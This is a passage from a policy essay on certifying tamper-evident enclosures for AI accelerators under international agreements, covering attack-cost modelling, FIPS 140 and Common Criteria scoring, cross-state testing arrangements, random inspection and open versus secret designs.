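Suppose the first enclosure costs $50,000 to open and each doubling of the number opened reduces the cost per enclosure by 20 per cent, so *r* is 0.8. The 16th would cost about $20,000 and the 10,000th about $2,600. A laboratory that opened 16 enclosures could therefore estimate *r* and roughly estimate the cost of opening a whole fleet, though extrapolating from 16 to 10,000 is risky. If it opened only one, it would measure a cost about 20 times that of opening the 10,000th.

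The standard would also have to specify which attackers the enclosure must resist. O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" as beyond the abilities and budget of "any relevant threat actor", so the same enclosure could be tamper-proof against a company but not against a state. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) separates commercial, non-state and state attackers, and argues that the goal should be tamper evidence supported by inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is also more optimistic about tamper evidence, which it rates as highly feasible within one to five years, and it names tamper-proof enclosures as a key difficulty for flexHEG.

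The laboratory would instead mix altered and untouched enclosures and ask inspectors to identify the altered ones without telling them how many there were. The untouched ones matter because a false accusation could damage an agreement. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1 per cent of untouched enclosures, inspecting 500 of them would produce about five false accusations.

### Fixed levels or a score

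An attack-potential score estimates how hard the best attack is, so it seems more useful for an AI agreement than a FIPS 140 level, but the total can mislead. Suppose two enclosures each score 35 points, the first with 25 for identification and 10 for exploitation, and the second with 10 and 25. A thief who wants one key might find them about equally difficult, but a state that wants to open 10,000 enclosures would much prefer the first, because it would only have to identify the attack once. An AI standard would therefore need a high minimum score for exploitation and should give little credit for identification.

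Existing scales also distinguish poorly between the most capable attackers. The highest category of expertise in the Common Criteria method, "multiple experts", covers both a team of five and a national laboratory. The method's points depend on judgement too, and rival states would have reasons to judge differently. They could more easily agree on whether a 0.3-millimetre drill had set off the sensors.

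Combining the two systems would probably work better than using either alone. Fixed requirements could cover whatever both sides can measure, such as the smallest hole the sensors must detect and the time the accelerator takes to disable itself. The laboratory could then report how many hours and dollars the best attack takes for the first unit and for the 16th, which would be more informative than points. The estimate should expire after a few years, as a payment terminal's approval does.

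The 25 design requirements that Petrie and Aarne list for flexHEG would be a reasonable place to start. Many of them, such as "infrequent false positives" and "resistance to invasive attacks", would need a numerical threshold before a laboratory could test them.

### Whose certificate would a rival accept?

American and Canadian authorities issue FIPS 140 certificates, and China would have little reason to trust one on an enclosure meant to restrain the United States. China has its own standard for cryptographic modules, GM/T 0028, which draws on the same international standard as FIPS 140-3 and also has four levels. The wording of the standard is therefore less of an obstacle than who does the testing. Even governments that recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates generally do so only up to EAL2, a fairly low grade, and China is not one of them.

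One solution is joint testing, in which engineers from both sides attack the same samples in one laboratory, so each side can see that the other has not rigged the test. Aarne and Petrie also favour close collaboration on the enclosure's design, because having to justify every choice would make it harder for engineers to hide a deliberate weakness. But a joint laboratory would also teach both sides how to attack the enclosure, and an engineer who noticed a flaw might report it only to their own side.

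With parallel national testing, each state attacks samples in its own laboratories and can use methods it would never show a rival. A state might hide a flaw it hoped to exploit, or invent one to delay the agreement. The parties could guard against invented flaws by requiring anyone who claimed a break to demonstrate it on a fresh sample, but they could not force a state to reveal a flaw it had found.

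The incentives improve if each bloc makes the enclosures for the other's chips, an arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider promising. The bloc that makes an enclosure then wants to find and fix every flaw, because its rival would benefit from any that remained. The bloc that owns the chips has the opposite incentive, so its tests would not reassure anyone else.

Random destructive inspection would instead check that the enclosures leaving the factory match the approved design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in 1,000. Inspectors would feed each one malformed inputs, trigger its disablement mechanism and image the chip in detail. If three million accelerators were produced a year, in enclosures of eight, inspectors would destroy 375 enclosures containing about $105 million of accelerators, or 0.1 per cent of production. Like inspections at data centres, this sampling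 would probably miss a handful of altered devices. It would also pass devices that matched the approved design even if that design was flawed.

Both sides have to trust that the choice is random. Each could submit a sealed secret number, and they could then open both and add them to select the serial numbers. Neither could steer the result as long as the factory had already fixed the list of devices.

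Aarne and Petrie would also assign guarantee processors at random to different testing facilities, none of them run by the manufacturer. The Cambridge team found that makers of payment terminals could choose a lenient laboratory, and random assignment would remove this problem.

Parallel testing is probably the easiest way to begin, because the states do not need to share a laboratory or reveal their methods. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to adopt a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology while it works on a permanent one. Random inspection could start at the same time, but joint design work would take longer.

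### Secret or open designs

Makers of HSMs have a serious reason for secrecy. Petrie and Aarne think hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, so obscurity is common practice. Publishing a membrane's chemistry could reveal which solvent removes the potting and leaves the conductors intact, and publishing the sensor limits would reveal how far an attacker could chill the device without setting off an alarm. Software makers can usually correct a flaw with an update, but a gap in a mesh stays in every unit until someone replaces the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues add that chip designers may fear losing intellectual property if they disclose too much.

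One argument for openness is that rivals have to trust the same device. Petrie and colleagues say it would have to be "fully open source and auditable". Aarne and Petrie argue that secrecy would do little against the most important attackers, because the participating states would presumably know how the system worked anyway. Secrecy would mainly keep out independent researchers, who have often found flaws that official testers missed. Kuhn broke the DS5002FP in a student laboratory, and Infineon's timing flaw went undetected through about 80 certification evaluations.

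The cost model from the previous section supports Aarne and Petrie on this point. Secrecy mainly raises *F*, the cost of developing an attack. If secrecy added $10 million, a state that opened 10,000 accelerators would pay only $1,000 more for each, and the state could learn much of the secret by dissecting its own chips. Secrecy helps more against a criminal group with three stolen units, a threat closer to the one HSM makers face.

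An essay from the think tank IFP, by a contributor to the flexHEG study, proposes a three-year open research programme, costing about $30 million, that would build a prototype and lead to industry standards. The essay argues for openness from decades of experience in cybersecurity, where "building securely means building openly". That experience comes largely from software and cryptography, so it is weaker evidence for developing meshes and potting openly.

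OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the part of a chip that stores its identity and checks its firmware, and seL4 is a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that designers might use them directly in a guarantee processor. Microsoft has also published the firmware of its Azure Integrated HSM. Anyone can study these designs, but studying them does not show whether a factory followed them. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer.

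Open enclosures are less advanced. Researchers have published designs for PUF covers and the spinning mesh, but none appears to have a Level 4 certificate, and the makers of certified enclosures disclose little. So nobody has shown that an enclosure can be both fully public and as strong as the best secret ones.

Publication should weaken some defences less than others. The 4758's membrane depends partly on camouflage, so a detailed description would help an attacker. But an attacker who knows the whole design of a PUF cover still has to measure the variations in each unit. Designers could similarly vary the layout of a conventional mesh between units, as Gore did for IBM's later cards.

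Aarne and Petrie want researchers to receive randomly selected devices to attack, with rewards for finding flaws. If the maker published the design and supplied samples before mass production, a flaw found by researchers would require a redesign and some delay. If the same flaw were found after a year of production, it could affect three million accelerators.
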